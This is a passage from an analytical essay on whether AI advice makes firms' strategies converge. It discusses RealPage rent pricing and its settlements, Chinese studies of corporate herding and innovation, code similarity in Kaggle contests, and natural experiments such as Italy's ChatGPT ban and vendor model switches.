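Even a small obstacle to rejecting a recommendation could greatly increase adherence. Suppose a landlord acting alone would earn the most at a rent of $1,431, and the software recommends $25 more. If demand falls by 3.3 percent for each 1 percent increase in rent, the higher rent makes up for nearly all the lost tenants, so following the recommendation costs the landlord only about 50 cents per apartment a month. That is less than $100 a month for a building with 200 apartments. A manager might well accept this loss to avoid the paperwork, much as the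 hotel managers left old prices in place to save effort. High adherence would then not be evidence of anchoring or of trust in the software.

The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It includes no financial penalties or findings of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It also may not discourage users from rejecting recommendations.

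Renters brought a separate case against RealPage and many landlords. The settlements in that case are worth almost $360 million, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). A federal court has since approved the settlements (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), which did not require a court to decide whether the software raised rents illegally.

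The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, doubts that limits on data will be enough. In its example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects the others to have received a similar recommendation and raises rents by 10 percent. Rents rise even though the recommendation contains no information about demand. A researcher would calculate a weight of advice of 0.5 and might call this anchoring, but each landlord would be responding sensibly to what its rivals would probably charge.

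### Investment by Chinese companies

In March 2026, Wang, Wu and Zhang published a study which found that Chinese companies that adopted generative AI showed less herding, or imitation of other firms, in their investment decisions. According to *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior*, an article on the website Securities.io, the effect was stronger in high-tech companies and in those not owned by the state. The proposed explanation is that companies copy their rivals when they lack information of their own, and that AI lets them assess a market earlier, so they have less reason to wait to see what others do. This fits the experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models relied mostly on their own information when trading.

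The companies that adopted AI may already have been less inclined to copy others. Good managers might both try new technology early and make more original investments. Comparing each company before and after adoption would remove differences that stay the same over time, but not the effect of a new chief executive who adopted AI and also changed how the company invests. Wang, Wu and Zhang acknowledge that such factors could make their estimate too high or too low.

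A finding of less herding can mean different things, depending on how researchers measure herding. One approach is to estimate how strongly a company's investment follows its rivals' earlier investment, after accounting for its own sales and prospects. If rivals raise their investment by 10 percent, a company that responds by investing 6 percent more is copying them more than one that invests 2 percent more. Another is to measure how far each company's investment is from the industry average.

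Measures of imitation and measures of similarity can give opposite results when companies share an AI adviser. If ten companies all raise investment by 8 percent in the same month because they received the same AI forecast, none of them has copied a rival. The first measure would show little herding, while the second would show almost identical choices. A study can therefore find that companies imitate each other less even as their choices become more alike.

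However, another Chinese study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Applications on the Differentiation of Enterprise Strategies* (Xing and Chen, 2025), analyzed listed companies from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that using AI made their strategies less distinct. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so most of the data concern earlier kinds of AI, such as systems for inspecting products or forecasting demand. Companies that install similar equipment may divide their spending in similar ways even if nobody asks an AI what strategy to choose.

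### Innovation and the problem of counting words

*The Inverted-U Relationship Between AI and Corporate Innovation Performance* (2026) covers 2,847 Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2023 (25,204 annual observations). In these data, invention patent applications rise with a company's use of AI up to a point, then fall as use increases further. The proposed reason for the fall is a "homogenization trap", in which companies that rely heavily on AI end up with the same standard solutions.

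The researchers estimated AI use by counting how often a company's annual report contained any of 73 terms related to AI, without observing whether the company used it. They then took the logarithm of that count plus one. The curve peaks at 2.948, which corresponds to only about 18 mentions. The terms they started from included "cloud computing" and "Internet of Things", so a company could score highly without using AI for any decision.

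The evidence that heavy use reduces innovation is also weak. The downward bend in the curve is significant only at the 10 percent level. Based on the published estimates, a company with 18 mentions of AI files roughly 25 percent more patent applications than one with none, and a company with 100 mentions still files about 16 percent more. The predicted number of applications falls below the level for companies with no mentions only after about 360 mentions, which is close to the highest count in the data. Even if the curve is right, it suggests that the benefits of AI shrink with heavy use, rather than that heavy users innovate less than companies that never mention it.

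Mentions of AI in annual reports are also a poor guide to how much companies use it. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines how companies in China exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors, a practice known as "AI washing." Companies that talked more about AI did not consistently invest more in it, and the mismatch was larger among those that had trouble raising money.

The paper also describes its test for homogenization inconsistently, calling it an analysis of patent texts but then referring to word frequencies in annual reports. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.324 among companies with high AI scores and 0.187 among those with low scores. But companies scored high because their reports contained the same set of AI terms, so some extra similarity was almost guaranteed. They may also have been concentrated in the same industries, such as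 electronics.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes by using the level of AI use among a company's peers to predict the company's own. This works only if peers' AI use affects the company's innovation solely through the company's own AI use. But if AI leads competitors to the same inventions, their AI use also affects the company directly, because they may patent an idea first. The method therefore assumes that part of the effect described by the homogenization trap does not exist.

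A better test would compare the technical content of patents from companies in the same industry and year, before and after they started using a particular AI system in research. It would also need to check whether the patents solve problems the same way, since two patents can describe different inventions in nearly identical language.

### Similar code, different solutions

An idea is easier to separate from its expression in software. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analyzed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same prediction problem, so differences between programs reflect how people chose to solve it.

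The title refers to one clear case of convergence. Programs that use random numbers often start from an arbitrary number called a seed, and many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 percent of Kaggle programs with a seed used 42. By May 2026, the share was 92 percent. AI assistants probably caused much of this increase, since even among programs by the same person, those with comments that looked AI-written were more likely to use 42. But the choice of seed is normally unrelated to how someone approached the problem.

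Burtch then measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the programs' text and by using a language model designed to capture what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' text became more alike, but their approaches did not significantly converge. Most of the textual convergence was in routine details, such as variable names and the commands for loading data and drawing charts. The commands that called machine-learning methods, which are closer to a contestant's strategy, did not become more alike.

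The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is good but not conclusive. One measure is the average distance between programs, and its estimate for approaches is too imprecise to rule out a decline as large as the one in the text. A second measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs differ, gives clearer support because it fell for the text but not for approaches. Contests with more AI-written comments did have somewhat more similar approaches on the first measure, but the link was only about half as strong as for the text.

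According to Burtch, people's work converges where they leave the choice to the AI. A Kaggle contestant may tell the assistant which method to use but not what to name the variables. Similarly, a manager who asks a chatbot to write up a finished plan will probably get familiar wording without changing the strategy. If the manager asks which market to enter, the strategy itself may become more like other firms'. Kaggle contestants also have unusually strong reasons to develop their own approach, because a leaderboard quickly shows them whether it beats the others, while companies making strategic choices get no such feedback.

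Researchers have also looked for convergence in rental listings, but they have measured only the text. *Platform Content Convergence* (2025) reports a significant difference in the average similarity of Airbnb listings before and after ChatGPT's release. Even if ChatGPT caused the difference, hosts with similar listings can run different businesses. For example, two hosts might both advertise a "cozy retreat" while one rents to business travelers by the night and the other to families by the month. To learn whether hosts' businesses had become more alike, researchers would have to compare their prices, minimum stays and guests.

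Firms can use similar wording to describe opposite strategies. Two retailers might use the same chatbot to write board papers in nearly identical language, even though one paper recommends entering Poland and the other recommends leaving it. Two papers that both recommend entering Poland would look much less alike if one were a page of figures and the other a long essay.

### Natural experiments that could settle the question

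No available data set links the model a firm consulted, the advice it received and the strategy it then chose. Calder-Wang and Kim know which program each landlord used and what rent it charged, but not what the program recommended. AI vendors have their customers' questions and the models' answers, but usually do not learn what the customers decided. Without all three, researchers cannot tell whether two firms made the same choice because they received the same advice or because they faced the same market.

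Researchers could partly fill the gap with natural experiments, events outside the firms' control that change the advice some of them receive. The clearest example is Italy's ChatGPT ban, which lasted about a month in spring 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban and relied more on industry-specific information. The negative effects were stronger among analysts who appeared to have used AI in earlier reports, which makes it more likely that the ban caused them.

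The result is weak evidence against convergence. Analysts who rely on industry-wide facts tend to write similar things about every company in the industry, so ChatGPT may have helped them see what was particular to each one. But testing for convergence requires comparing analysts with each other, and two analysts could each use ChatGPT to write a more detailed report on the same company and still reach the same conclusion. Analysts also forecast profits rather than choose strategies, and a month is too short to observe many investment decisions.

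RealPage's purchase of LRO could have been another natural experiment, because it put two groups of landlords under one software company. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. But the company kept the programs separate, so the advice landlords received may hardly have changed.

The 2025 settlement may provide a better test because the two sides predict opposite effects on rents. If rivals' confidential data helped raise rents, RealPage's users should charge less, relative to other landlords, once the software stops using those data. Doane and colleagues expect rents to rise because the restrictions would remove a source of competition. If the cause was a shared pricing rule or a shared error, rents might barely change. The settlement also makes recommendations easier to reject, so researchers would have to separate the effect of that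 change from the effect of the data restrictions. They could start with landlords who had always reviewed each recommendation by hand, since the new override rules should affect them less.

AI outages are more common than bans, but most last only hours, so managers can postpone a strategic decision until the system is back or ask another chatbot. An outage would be more useful to researchers if it fell on the deadline for many comparable decisions, such as bids for public contracts. They could then check whether bids from companies that relied on the affected system became less alike than usual, while bids from other companies did not.

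Model switches, when a vendor replaces one model with another for all its customers, are probably the most promising events to study. Researchers can put the same strategic questions to both models beforehand and measure how the advice changes. Suppose the old model recommends expanding abroad in 80 percent of runs and the new one in 40 percent. Suppose also that after the switch, the share of the vendor's customers that expand falls from 50 to 42 percent, while the share among comparable firms with other vendors falls from 50 to 49 percent. The switch then accounts for a drop of 7 percentage points. Dividing this by the 40-point change in the advice gives about 0.18, so a 10-point change in how often the model recommends expanding changes the share of firms that expand by almost 2 points.

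This design would also separate the effect of shared advice from that of a shared market, because news about foreign demand should affect customers of all vendors. It requires a model whose advice changes sharply on a known date, and many firms that do not switch vendors in response. Researchers would need to know which firms use which model. OpenAI and Microsoft already analyze how organizations use their products, so a vendor could match usage records to its customers' later investments without revealing what any single firm had asked.
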